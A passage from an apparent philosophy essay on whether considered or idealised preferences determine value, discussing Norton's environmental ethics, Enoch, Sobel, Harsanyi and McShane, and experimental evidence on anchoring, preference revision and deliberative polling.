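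This theory still differs from one based on stated preferences. If Ruth needs money and tells the company that she wants to sell, the gravel pit remains worse for her by the standard of every procedure she accepts. But the theory gives actual attitudes a larger role than Norton did. If someone rejects every procedure except rereading a single pamphlet, the theory's definite answers for that person will simply be the pamphlet's. To avoid this, the theory would need a minimum standard for procedures that applies whether or not the person accepts it. A ban on relying on clear factual errors seems the easiest to defend, because such errors also defeat the person's own aims. But it would not exclude a pamphlet that, like the egoist's novel, contains no errors.

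### Considered preferences as a way of making decisions

The argument from evidence is more damaging when someone has to make a decision. Even if there is a fact about what Ruth would want after a year alone, a trustee who has to decide about the meadow this week can't know it. If he says that Ruth would, on reflection, want woodland, she can't check his claim, and a cousin who says Ruth would want hay has equally good grounds. In practice, whoever sounds more confident may win the dispute.

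Norton's local test gives the trustee a better approach, which is to look for a particular want that conflicts with a well-supported belief. Suppose the man who wants a cabin on the lakeshore also wants to fish in clear water, and believes that his septic tank won't affect it. A biologist can measure what similar tanks have done to similar lakes, and her measurements don't depend on anyone's preferences or opinions. No one has to choose a complete idealisation procedure, because nearly any procedure the man would accept would correct his mistakes about his own lake. Once he knows her results, he can be asked, or ask himself, whether he still wants the cabin there.

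The test has limits even in this favourable case. It shows that the man can't have both the cabin and clear water, but he could still choose the cabin. It also doesn't identify another place to build. And it works only if the cabin conflicts with something else he wants. If he doesn't care about clear water, the measurements give him no reason to change his mind, and someone who wants to stop him must appeal to an ideal or to other people's interests. Calling that objection his considered preference would hide its source.

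A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested starting with modest improvements that people would trust more than their present judgement, then letting each improved version of a person choose the next. Carlsmith agreed that this was reasonable. The reader warned that the method soon becomes less useful, once it has dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems, and that even simple steps involve value judgements.

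Ruth could agree to read the surveys and get some sleep before she decides, since she would approve of both however she spent the year. Choosing whether to spend the year alone or with her neighbours is different, because each choice would lead her to approve of it and regret the other. If her trustee has to arrange the year for her, the best he can do is explain where each choice seems likely to lead and ask which she wants. Her answer will be a stated preference. He should follow it because the decision is hers, but he shouldn't claim that it tells him what she would want after ideal reflection.

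## Whether considered preferences reduce to objective values

Ruth's trustee can follow her answer without thinking it a good one. But Norton hoped to use considered preferences to show that some wants, including many that damage nature, don't deserve to be satisfied. A test strict enough to show this invites an objection opposite to the sceptic's. If a want counts only when it fits the right ideals, the ideals may already tell us what is valuable, and asking what anyone would prefer may add nothing.

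On this view, considered preferences reduce to *objective values*, meaning values that things have regardless of what anyone wants or would want. A critic might say that anyone who can explain why a thoughtful person would give up cruelty must already know that cruelty is bad.

### What supports an ideal

Norton requires people to hold their ideals on rational grounds, and he thinks that the kinship between humans and other species supports an ideal of harmony with nature. The kinship is well established, but someone could accept that humans and wolves have common ancestors and draw no conclusion about how to treat wolves. Getting from kinship to harmony requires a further principle, such as that people owe their relatives some consideration, and that principle also needs support.

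People's wanting to live by the ideal of harmony isn't enough to justify it. Norton himself warned that if ideals were only further preferences, his theory would collapse into strong anthropocentrism. Its fitting a person's other beliefs isn't enough either, because an ideal of mastery fits the beliefs of someone like the machine operators Morito describes, who enjoy flattening groves. That leaves the possibility that harmony is a better ideal than mastery, which would explain both why people who reflect well prefer it and why they are right to.

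Norton could accept this and give up less of his position than one might expect, because a value can depend on people without depending on what they want. Perhaps greed and cruelty stunt human lives even when greedy and cruel people are content. If so, harmony with nature would be a good ideal because of what it does for human beings, and Norton could still deny that orchids have value of their own. Norton's Jains, who spare insects for their own spiritual good, seem to reason this way. Considered preferences would then be evidence of what is valuable but wouldn't make it valuable.

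The charge is more serious for philosophers who think that preferences make things valuable. Sobel calls an account of well-being *subjective* if it holds that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. Brandt and Harsanyi hold such views, and for them the right sort of desire is an informed one.

### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason such philosophers have to prefer informed desires to actual ones. He compares desires to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to repair your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, any reading would be right and you would have no reason to repair it. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if desires help them detect what is good, but if desires determine what is good, it is unclear why uninformed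 desires would do this less well.

Carlsmith later used a similar comparison to ask which idealisation procedure is the right one. Enoch draws the stronger conclusion that subjectivists have no reason to idealise at all. Relying on actual desires suits the spirit of their theory but often gives the wrong answer, as with the woman who desperately wants a marriage that is bound to fail. Informed desires give better answers, but Enoch suspects philosophers chose them to match answers they already accepted on other grounds.

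Sobel describes how Enoch dismisses the alternatives. One is that giving the right answers is reason enough to accept a theory. Enoch replies that many different theories could be built to give the right answers, so a good one needs something more in its favour. Another, from the philosopher David Lewis, appeals to what people ordinarily do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and then trust their desires more. Enoch agrees that they do this, but thinks they do it because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to find out.

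Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute revisionary theories. A philosopher defending such a theory can admit that people ordinarily treat values as independent facts, argue that they are mistaken, and propose informed desires as the best replacement. Sobel points out that this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as roughly this kind of proposal.

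### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel also thinks that Enoch overlooked the best reason to idealise. When people learn what something is like and lose interest in it, they often say that they never really wanted it. They wanted what they had imagined. In this sense, informed desires are more truly desires for their objects. So a subjectivist who thinks that getting X is good for someone because she wants X has a reason to check that X is what she wants, and can do so without first knowing what is good for her.

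Sobel illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They need no view about which flavour should win. They are trying to get right what each ice cream would be like for her to eat, which is not a fact about value. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to give familiar answers would be unlikely to choose full information, since critics complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want.

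Enoch could say that a person's good is supposed to suit her as she actually is, and that only her actual desires guarantee this. But people can learn that something suits them before they want it. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and Sobel remarks that it would be strange to refuse to ask for fear of acquiring alien desires.

This is a good defence of giving people information about their options, but it doesn't justify much else. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what the options would be like, and he argued in 1994 that no one could have such a forecast of all her possible lives. His rationale also doesn't support Norton's ideals, because the machine operator knows what a flattened grove looks like and wants that result.

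Another difficulty with the ice cream example is that the taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, so the test may only show her how to get something she already wanted. Donald Hubin builds a theory on this idea. He counts only people's actual intrinsic desires, those for things in themselves, and treats disappointment as a sign that a person never had such a desire for what she got. Enoch demands a special justification for this too, because Hubin still has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't. That demand seems too strong. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. If a subjectivist needs an independent theory of value before she can discount that desire, the standard is too high for almost any theory that starts from desires.

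Enoch continued the argument against Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Other philosophers have answered the original challenge differently. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way that most subjectivists suppose. The essay *Normative Reasons* compares values with colours. Suppose that whether something is white depends on how it looks to people. A white shirt still looks red under a red lamp, and we can say that the lamp misleads us without believing that whiteness is independent of how things look. The essay argues that ordinary talk about reasons likewise implies only that people can be wrong about them, which subjectivists can accept.

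The comparison with colour shows that idealising can make sense even when there is no independent fact to track. But people mostly agree that daylight is better than a red lamp for judging colours, and they see things in daylight every day, whereas they disagree about which conditions are best for forming desires, and nobody has ever been fully informed.

### Harsanyi on substantive goods

The philosopher Tim Scanlon argued that a person's well-being depends on *substantive goods*, such as friendship and knowledge. In his view, people want friends because they understand that friends are good for them, so wanting them can't be what makes friendship good.

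Harsanyi accepts Scanlon's list of goods but argues that these things are good because people want them, rather than the reverse. Friendship, he says, would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy each other's company, even if they understood how useful companions can be. It is good for humans because they want it, and nearly all of them want it because they share the same nature and needs. He adds that Scanlon admits he can't explain what makes the things on his list good.

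Scanlon could agree about the solitary creatures by saying that friendship is good for beings who are *able* to enjoy it, whether or not they want it. The two views could differ about someone who could enjoy friendship but doesn't want it. Harsanyi would usually assume that such a person doesn't know what he is missing, because most people who know about friendship value it highly. On that assumption, both theories recommend that he make friends. They disagree only if he knows exactly what friendship would be like for him and still doesn't want it, in which case Scanlon can say that he is missing something good and Harsanyi has to deny it.

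Harsanyi defends this kind of verdict with the example of Peter, a gifted young man who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly think that Peter has misjudged his abilities, his chances of getting a job or how long his interest will last. But Harsanyi thinks it would be inappropriate to tell Peter that he has chosen wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter doesn't want to choose by that standard. Harsanyi can't imagine what an argument for imposing that standard on him would look like. He thinks a person's preferences can be judged only by that person's own informed preferences and by the interests of other people that morality protects.

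This is convincing about Peter, partly because both careers are respectable. John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass is harder. Harsanyi thinks that the man probably has a psychological disturbance rather than a genuine preference, and that this diagnosis becomes more plausible the more pointless the behaviour seems. But counting grass seems pointless only to someone who has a view about what is worth doing. If the man is calm, well informed and happy with his work, its pointlessness is the only evidence that anything is wrong with him, and Harsanyi's diagnosis depends on a judgement about value. To keep to his own two standards, Harsanyi would have to accept the man's preference as genuine.

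### The convergence hypothesis

Norton proposed that this question mostly doesn't affect what environmentalists should do. According to his *convergence hypothesis*, people who consider the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable believer in nature's intrinsic value can also accept. Norton describes this as an empirical hypothesis. Rolston quotes him as claiming only that the interests of humans and other species usually converge.

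Westra (1997), in *Why Norton's Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics*, claims that weak anthropocentrism fails to answer difficult cases. She prefers an "ethics of integrity", a holistic view centred on ecosystems. Rolston gives some such cases. In one, ducks feeding in ponds swallow spent lead shot along with the grit they need for their gizzards, and later die slowly of lead poisoning. Two to three million ducks and geese used to die this way each year. The duck population hardly changed, because ducks reproduce quickly. Hunters resisted steel shot because it cost a little more and wore out their guns a little faster. Rolston asks why someone who finds intrinsic value only in humans should count the ducks' suffering at all.

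In another of his cases, a clinic at the University of Pennsylvania inflicted severe head injuries on primates for more than a decade to study the injuries people suffer in sports and car crashes. The research would probably have benefited people in the long run.

A weak anthropocentrist doesn't have to approve of either practice, because she can appeal to an ideal of not causing needless suffering. But Rolston argues that if there were nothing bad about the primates' suffering, people ought to be callous to it. Likewise, an ideal of sparing the ducks seems reasonable *because* lead poisoning is bad for them, and if so, the ideal depends on a value that Norton's theory leaves out. She could say instead that cruelty coarsens people. That is plausible for researchers who injure primates deliberately, but less so for hunters, since most of the poisoned ducks die out of sight.

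Rolston also complains that Norton keeps changing what counts as a human benefit. Norton wants sheep farmers to accept wolves, partly so that future generations can experience real wilderness. Rolston replies that, on this account, only the tingle our grandchildren will feel when the wolves howl matters, and the wolves themselves don't. He expects Norton to find some human benefit in any species he mentions, even a rare fly whose habitat is in the way of a new hospital. This worry is fair, because if Norton could count any reason for protecting a species as a human value, no evidence could count against the convergence hypothesis. He could avoid this problem by saying in advance which human values he means, but then the ducks may well be a counterexample.

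### Love, respect and awe

Even complete agreement about policy wouldn't show that the two sides value nature in the same way. In *Anthropocentrism vs. Nonanthropocentrism* (2007), the philosopher Katie McShane accepted the convergence hypothesis for the sake of argument and asked what each theory implies about how people should *feel*. She defined anthropocentrism as the view that the nonhuman world has value only because, and only to the extent that, it serves human interests. But people who love a forest, respect it, or are in awe of it treat it as mattering in a way that doesn't depend entirely on what it does for them. Anthropocentrism therefore implies that these attitudes are mistaken, which McShane counts as a drawback for anyone who thinks they are sometimes appropriate. In *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value* (2007), she similarly takes claims about a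 thing's intrinsic value to be claims about the distinctive way we have reason to care about it.

Norton replied that he loves wolves, his dog Max and Van Gogh's paintings without thinking that any of them has value independent of humans. He works to protect wolves so that future people can love them too, and he sees nothing selfish in this. He thinks McShane's argument works only against strong anthropocentrists. He compares philosophers who won't call his attachment love to cynics who dismiss every heroic act as disguised selfishness. He also blames the division of all values into instrumental and intrinsic, which he traces to René Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

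He had another reason to be wary of judging environmentalists by their feelings. In the 1980s, he says, the Deep Ecologists, who put great weight on inner motives, classed Gifford Pinchot with the robber barons, although Pinchot had secured 172 million acres of national forest for the public.

McShane (2008) replied that she had claimed only that anthropocentrists' love for their dogs is in tension with their theory, not that they can't love them. Norton's concern for future people gives him a reason to preserve wolves, but it isn't his reason for loving them. She also denied relying on a philosopher's distinction, because people draw a similar one when they say a man doesn't really love a woman and is just using her.

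McShane concedes that the matter is less clear when the interests at stake aren't the lover's own. People can love a woman for her kindness, even though it mostly benefits others. But if someone claimed to respect a woman while thinking her value lay entirely in how well she served men's interests, we would doubt the claim.

McShane seems right that Norton's examples don't answer her, since a person can love a dog while holding a theory that can't make sense of that love. However, she assumes that considered preferences matter because they show what is in people's interests. Norton's 1984 definition also lets value come from ideals, and one possible ideal is that people should love wolves for the wolves' own sake. Someone who adopted that ideal would no longer face a tension between their love and their theory. But then wolves would no longer matter only because they serve human interests,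 so by McShane's definition this person would not be an anthropocentrist.

McShane thinks Norton would lose very little by deleting the word "human" from his definitions. The preferences of wolves and deer could then count, but orchids have no preferences.

### A coherent person with terrible aims

Suppose Victor wants to torture a stranger. He has no false beliefs about what he would be doing, and he can imagine her pain vividly, which is part of why he wants to do it. His aims are consistent, and when he thinks calmly about the kind of person he is, he approves.

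Some philosophers would say that nobody could be like this without contradicting himself. One argument, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that Victor must think his aims worth pursuing because they are the aims of a rational being, so he must think the stranger's aims worth pursuing too. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is always in some way incoherent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, tries to show where her argument goes wrong. Victor could answer the Kantian argument by saying that he pursues his aims because they are his, and that he has never claimed they deserve anyone else's support. This answer is monstrous, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

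If Victor is possible, a theorist who defines a person's good by informed desire seems to have to say that torturing the stranger would be good for Victor. She can add that it would be far worse for the stranger, and wrong. Harsanyi can say this because he judges preferences by moral norms as well as by the person's own interests. He also excludes preferences about what happens to others from his measure of social welfare, so Victor's wish would presumably get no weight against the stranger's. But a moral rule is what excludes Victor's wish, which is as well informed as the theorist's own and would have survived any further information.

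The drawback is greater for someone who thinks that people's *reasons* for acting also depend on their informed desires. She can call Victor cruel and have him locked up, but she can't say that he has a reason to stop unless his other aims give him one.

Norton could say that Victor's ideal of cruelty lacks rational support. Since Victor has his facts right and his beliefs are consistent, the fault must lie in the ideal itself. Norton would then be judging the ideal by a standard that doesn't depend on what Victor would prefer. Without such a standard, he has to accept that Victor's want is a considered preference like any other.

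A believer in objective values can say, as most people would want to, that Victor is wrong about what is worth doing. She then has to explain what he has missed, given that he knows everything about the stranger's pain that he could learn from science or imagination. Harsanyi, who thought James Griffin based values on "nonnatural qualities", asked him how we could recognise such qualities and why we should be guided by them if they existed. Victor could ask the same, and the believer in objective values may have no answer that would move him. She also has to say how far her objective values extend, because if they rank careers as well as condemning torture, she may have to tell Peter to do mathematics.

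She could limit objective values to a few, such as that suffering is bad, and leave everything else to informed preferences. That would rule out Victor's aim but let Peter study history and the man on the lawn go on counting. Considered preferences would still matter a great deal on this mixed view, since no one can choose a career just by knowing that suffering is bad. But the view would be hard to combine with Norton's anthropocentrism. If the stranger's pain is bad whatever Victor wants, then a duck's slow death from lead poisoning seems to be bad whatever hunters want, unless someone can explain why only human suffering counts.

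## What deliberation does to people's preferences

If suffering is bad regardless of what anyone wants, and the value of everything else depends on informed preferences, then Peter should study history provided he would still want to after thinking it over. Philosophers usually settle such questions by imagining what the person would want after deliberating. Economists and political scientists have asked real people to think again about investments, lotteries and public policies, and recorded what they preferred afterwards.

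These studies can show whether a preference changes, how long the change lasts and whether people endorse it, but they can rarely show that the later preference deserves more weight than the earlier one. Researchers can use prices to check whether an energy customer has switched to the better of two tariffs, but with most preferences, they can only compare what a person wants now with what the same person wanted before.

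### What people say they would pay

The survival of a marsh has no market price to guide an agency deciding whether to let a port replace it. *Contingent valuation* is a survey method for estimating that value. An interviewer describes the marsh, a plan to protect it, and how people would pay for the plan, for instance through a local tax. She then asks each household for the most it would pay, or whether it would vote for the plan at a given cost. The analyst multiplies the average answer by the number of households. The total can include what the marsh is worth to people who never expect to visit it, which nobody could infer from what they buy or where they travel.

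Economists working for the state of Alaska used the method after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. They estimated that American households together would have paid about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill. With so much money at stake, critics began to test how much the answers depended on what people thought they were paying for.

In the best-known test, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*. Perhaps people pictured a single oil-soaked bird, or named the sum they would give to any good cause. If so, their answers could be sincere, but an agency could learn almost nothing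 from them about how much more people value saving 200,000 birds than 2,000. Defenders of contingent valuation, such as Richard Carson, reply that many well-designed surveys do find that people offer more money for more of a good. This only partly answers the problem, because it is hard to say how much more they should offer.

The wording of the question matters too. People usually name a much larger sum when asked how much compensation they would want for losing the marsh than when asked how much they would pay to keep it. Even a figure the interviewer happens to mention can affect the answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, cite two earlier studies in which people said they would pay more for a public good if the interviewer had first asked them about a higher sum.

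### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

People may take an interviewer's figure as a hint about what the plan costs. Ariely and colleagues used figures that could not be a hint. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Depending on the product, students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those with numbers below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

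But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever number they had. They seemed to know which of two similar things they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students, listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. Before listening, one group read that they would be asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents. A second group read the same thing with 50 cents as the figure, and a third saw no figure. Everyone then stated, nine times, the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents, the 10-cent group for 40 cents, and the group that saw no figure for 44 cents.

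These people knew what they were pricing, because they had just heard it. After each answer, a computer also asked whether they would accept five cents less or five cents more, and if their replies didn't fit the price they had named, it asked them to reconsider. The 50-cent group still wanted more money. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, settle on one for some accidental reason, and then keep their later answers consistent with it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three further studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

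The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the test on ordinary goods and found only very weak effects. Even a modest effect is awkward for anyone who takes consistency as the mark of a considered preference, because a listener who asks for 60 cents can be as consistent as one who asks for 40. Norton's test wouldn't help, since few world views imply anything about the price of an unpleasant noise. Sugden takes evidence of this kind as a reason to value opportunity without assuming that preferences are stable. An agency that has to put a price on a marsh can't take this approach, because it needs an amount as well as a ranking.

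### Letting people correct their own choices

People find it hard to notice an anchor's influence on them. It is easier to show them contradictions in their preferences, and researchers have done this in several experiments to see which way people would resolve them.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Each investment would determine the student's yearly income from the age of 65, and the riskier ones could turn out much better or much worse than the safe ones. The students made 37 choices, many of which were the same choice in a different form. For example, one screen presented an investment as two successive gambles, and another showed only the overall chance of each final income. According to standard decision theory, this difference shouldn't affect what anyone chooses, but the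 students' initial answers were inconsistent in 26 per cent of the pairs that differed only in this way.

The experimenters then put both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. The students could change one answer, both, or neither. If their preferences among some investments formed a circle, like the stamp collector's, they could also rank those investments. Between two and four weeks later, 237 of them came back and did it all again.

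The students who came back revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent pairs so that they matched. Their answers contained 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies before any revision and 8.4 per cent by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 per cent of the possible cases to 5.3 per cent. Part of the improvement had disappeared by the start of the second session, but the students were still more consistent than at the start of the first. Most of them faced different amounts of money the second time, so they can't simply have remembered their answers.

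Many of these students hadn't regarded circular preferences as absurd. Shortly before making their choices, they read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three piles of prizes were circular. More than half said they could imagine feeling the same way about some choices. When the experimenters later showed them that their own preferences were circular, they usually agreed to rank the options.

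Reconsideration didn't reduce violations of one principle, which requires people to make the same choice at a later stage whether or not they had to turn down a safe investment to get there. Students broke it 13.9 per cent of the time at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Perhaps they thought what they had given up was relevant. When students kept any inconsistent pair of choices, they most often explained that the two situations differed enough to justify choosing differently.

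The reasons students gave for revising are harder to interpret. For 46 per cent of the revisions, they said they had made a mistake the first time. For another 38 per cent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as signs that students accepted the principle, because the second suggests that they had come to understand their preferences better. But someone could also give the second answer because the questions had created a new preference. The same doubt arose about the walker, whose ten minutes by the path may have either uncovered or created her preference for leaving the orchid.

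Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would prefer under ideal conditions, and cite Railton among others for the idea that such preferences matter. They also look for evidence that students were moving towards preferences they already had, in which case their final choices in the two sessions should agree more often than their first choices did. Agreement rose from 68.1 per cent for first choices to 72.2 per cent for final choices, and from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent among students who faced the same sums both times. This gives the assumption some support, but more than a fifth of the second group's final choices still differed from one month to the next.

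### Whether people revise because they agree

People may also remove a contradiction because someone in authority has pointed it out. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9 per cent of those pairs. So they didn't change their answers merely because they were asked to reconsider them. But the screens for those pairs mentioned no contradiction, so the check doesn't show whether students felt obliged to remove a contradiction when one was pointed out.

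Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) devised a better check in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about six principles of rational choice. One principle is that someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still pick soup when the pie has run out. Another, called *independence*, is that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should also prefer a coin toss between A and some other prize to a coin toss between B and that same prize. Each principle also had an opposite rule. Under the opposites of these two, people would switch from soup to salad when the pie ran out, or reverse their preference between the lotteries when the coin toss was added.

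The participants first decided, for each rule, whether to let the experimenters choose for them by that rule or to choose for themselves. About 85 per cent accepted the standard principles, and about 10 per cent accepted the opposite rules. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. People who had accepted a principle broke it 30 per cent of the time, no less often than people who had rejected it. Finally, the participants saw each of their violations next to the rule and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The experimenters might pay them according to any of these decisions.

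The same experimenters ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on independence and its opposite. The table shows what people in each experiment did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted.

| Rule and setting | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard principles, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
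| Six opposite rules, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule usually kept the rule if it was a standard principle and dropped it if it was the opposite of one, as one would expect if they were judging the rules on their merits. Online participants gave up their own choices for an opposite rule exactly as often as for a standard principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants paid less attention and understood less, which seems likely. But the online result means that a revision alone is poor evidence of agreement with a rule, because some people will revise their choices to fit any rule they are shown.

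The online results give another reason for caution. The participants also took a test that measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If better thinking led people to accept independence, one would expect the higher scorers to favor it more than the lower scorers did. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, and suggest that some people may use a rule to help with choices they find difficult.

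Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new preregistered experiment with 451 people, using the principle in the soup example. They confirm that people say they want to follow the standard principles, but find that people treat their violations as mistakes for only two of the six: the soup principle and the ban on circular preferences. They find no evidence of this for the other four, including independence. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated principle even when shown it. There were also few data for some principles. In the original laboratory experiment, people changed their choices in 79 per cent of their conflicts with the rule of always choosing the same way between the same two lotteries, but there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule for comparison.

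If Bayle and colleagues are right, the procedure works best on principles simple enough to grasp at a glance, where people least need help. A method that explained the harder principles more thoroughly might do better, but the explanation could itself persuade people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) criticizes both existing methods on this ground, saying that teaching people a principle in the abstract first and confronting them directly both involve some "education" or "preaching".

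People also become more consistent through practice. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of people who violated independence fell from 32 to 25 per cent over five rounds of choices between lotteries, though that drop could be due to chance. Violations of several other principles fell more clearly. Economists who believe in underlying preferences would predict this kind of change, but so would Ariely and colleagues, for people who remember their earlier answers and stick to them.

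### Answering after a discussion

In all these experiments, people reconsidered alone. In *deliberative valuation*, people talk with each other before they answer. A small group might meet two or three times to discuss the marsh and question a biologist and a harbour engineer, and members might talk to their families between meetings. Each member then states privately what they would pay, or the group agrees on a single recommendation or sum.

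Group deliberation addresses some weaknesses of the individual survey. Someone who first hears about a marsh from an interviewer has a few minutes to decide what it is worth, and may not think to ask how many other marshes there are. In a group, somebody will probably ask. People can also object to the question, for instance by saying that the port should pay for the damage. In an ordinary survey, the analyst often has to discard such an answer or record it as an offer to pay nothing.

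When a deliberating group's average differs from a survey's, it is hard to know why. The group's members have had more information, more time and the company of other people, and any of these could explain the difference. They may also be answering a different question. A woman filling in a form alone may consider what her household can afford, while in a room with her neighbours she may consider what the town ought to do. She can answer either question carefully. If the group has to agree on one sum, a confident speaker can also change it a lot without giving a reason.

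To separate these influences, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the information alone, receive and discuss it, or do neither, and then ask them all the same question. The choice of experts and the first figure mentioned would still affect the answers. If an arbitrary number can affect the price someone puts on a noise she has just heard, it may also affect a group's first proposal, even if the members then discuss that proposal carefully.

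### A weekend in Dallas

The largest tests of group deliberation concern policy opinions, not prices. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a representative sample of the public, bring the same people together with balanced information, and survey them again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) follows up one such poll, which brought 523 registered American voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. Another 844 voters stayed home and answered essentially the same questions.

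Over the weekend, the participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They met in moderated groups of about thirteen and questioned experts with differing views. An advisory committee with members from different sides had checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes on 26 of them.

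By Sunday, the two parties had moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Opinion shifted by 40 percentage points on some proposals, among Republicans on the toughest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The voters who had stayed at home hardly changed their views. On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. Because the direction depended on the subject, whoever chooses the subjects has some influence over where people end up overall.

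Ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back to their original opinions. Their policy views still differed from the ones they started with, but the long-term effect seems to disappear when their changes are compared with those of the other voters over the same period.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if the aim is to consult the public. A government that wants to know what people think when they have just considered an issue properly can ask them on the Sunday, before memories fade and one-sided news takes over. This is a reasonable use of such a poll, but it assumes that the view people hold on Sunday is the better one. A sceptic could say that people adopted some unusual opinions in a hotel and returned to sounder ones at home. The figures fit both accounts. The sceptic's is less plausible if participants forgot what they had learned, and more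 plausible if they remembered it and changed their minds anyway, perhaps after seeing how a policy affected people they knew. Researchers could use surveys to test what participants remember and ask why they went back to their earlier views.

The weekend also had a longer-lasting effect. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the voters who had not attended. Fishkin and colleagues trace the differences in voting to a lasting increase in political engagement. So the weekend may have changed how people chose more than what they thought of particular policies. Defenders of considered preferences could welcome this, since a habit of thinking about politics may lead to better choices later. But the gap doesn't show that either group voted more wisely.

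More evidence about lasting effects may come from a similar poll in July 2024, which Siu describes in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*. Over 400 first-time voters discussed climate change, social media regulation and energy independence, and two later surveys were designed to track their attitudes and voting.

None of this research settles Ruth's choice between a year alone and a year with her neighbours. The Dallas experiment compared people who deliberated together with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the same people would have reached the same opinions by reading the briefing materials at home. The experiments on lotteries show that the arrangement matters, because what people revised depended on which rule they saw and in what setting.

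### Chesapeake Bay

Some changes in what people value take far longer than a weekend or an hour in a laboratory. In a 2015 book, Norton describes how people around Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, came to see it differently over many years. They had thought of the bay mainly as a source of goods for a growing economy. But rivers carried in much of the pollution that harmed it, some from farms in states that don't border it. As people learned this, they began to think of the bay as part of a *watershed*, all the land that drains into it, and to feel responsible for more of that land.

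Norton saw this as a change in what people valued as well as in what they knew, brought about by the public process of managing the bay. Residents, officials and scientists argued over particular problems, tried things and learned from the results, without first having to settle whether nature has intrinsic value or adopt a complete world view. This is less demanding than the deliberation Norton described in 1984, and it has the advantage that people actually did it.

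The case is also a good example of transformative value, but it can't show that people's judgement improved. Norton acknowledges that reluctant groups sometimes join the discussions only because someone outside the community threatens them with stricter state or federal controls. A farmer who fences his cattle out of a stream may have learned what manure does to Chesapeake Bay, may want to keep an inspector away, or may have noticed that his neighbours now disapprove of muddy streams. These influences probably all grew over the same years, and there was no control case where people had the science without the threats.

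Some of the change may have happened without anyone changing their mind. Over several decades, older residents die and new ones move in, perhaps because they already like clean water. Interviewing the same people every few years would show whether their own values changed. Comparing towns that faced the threat of regulation early with similar towns that faced it late would help show how much the threat mattered.

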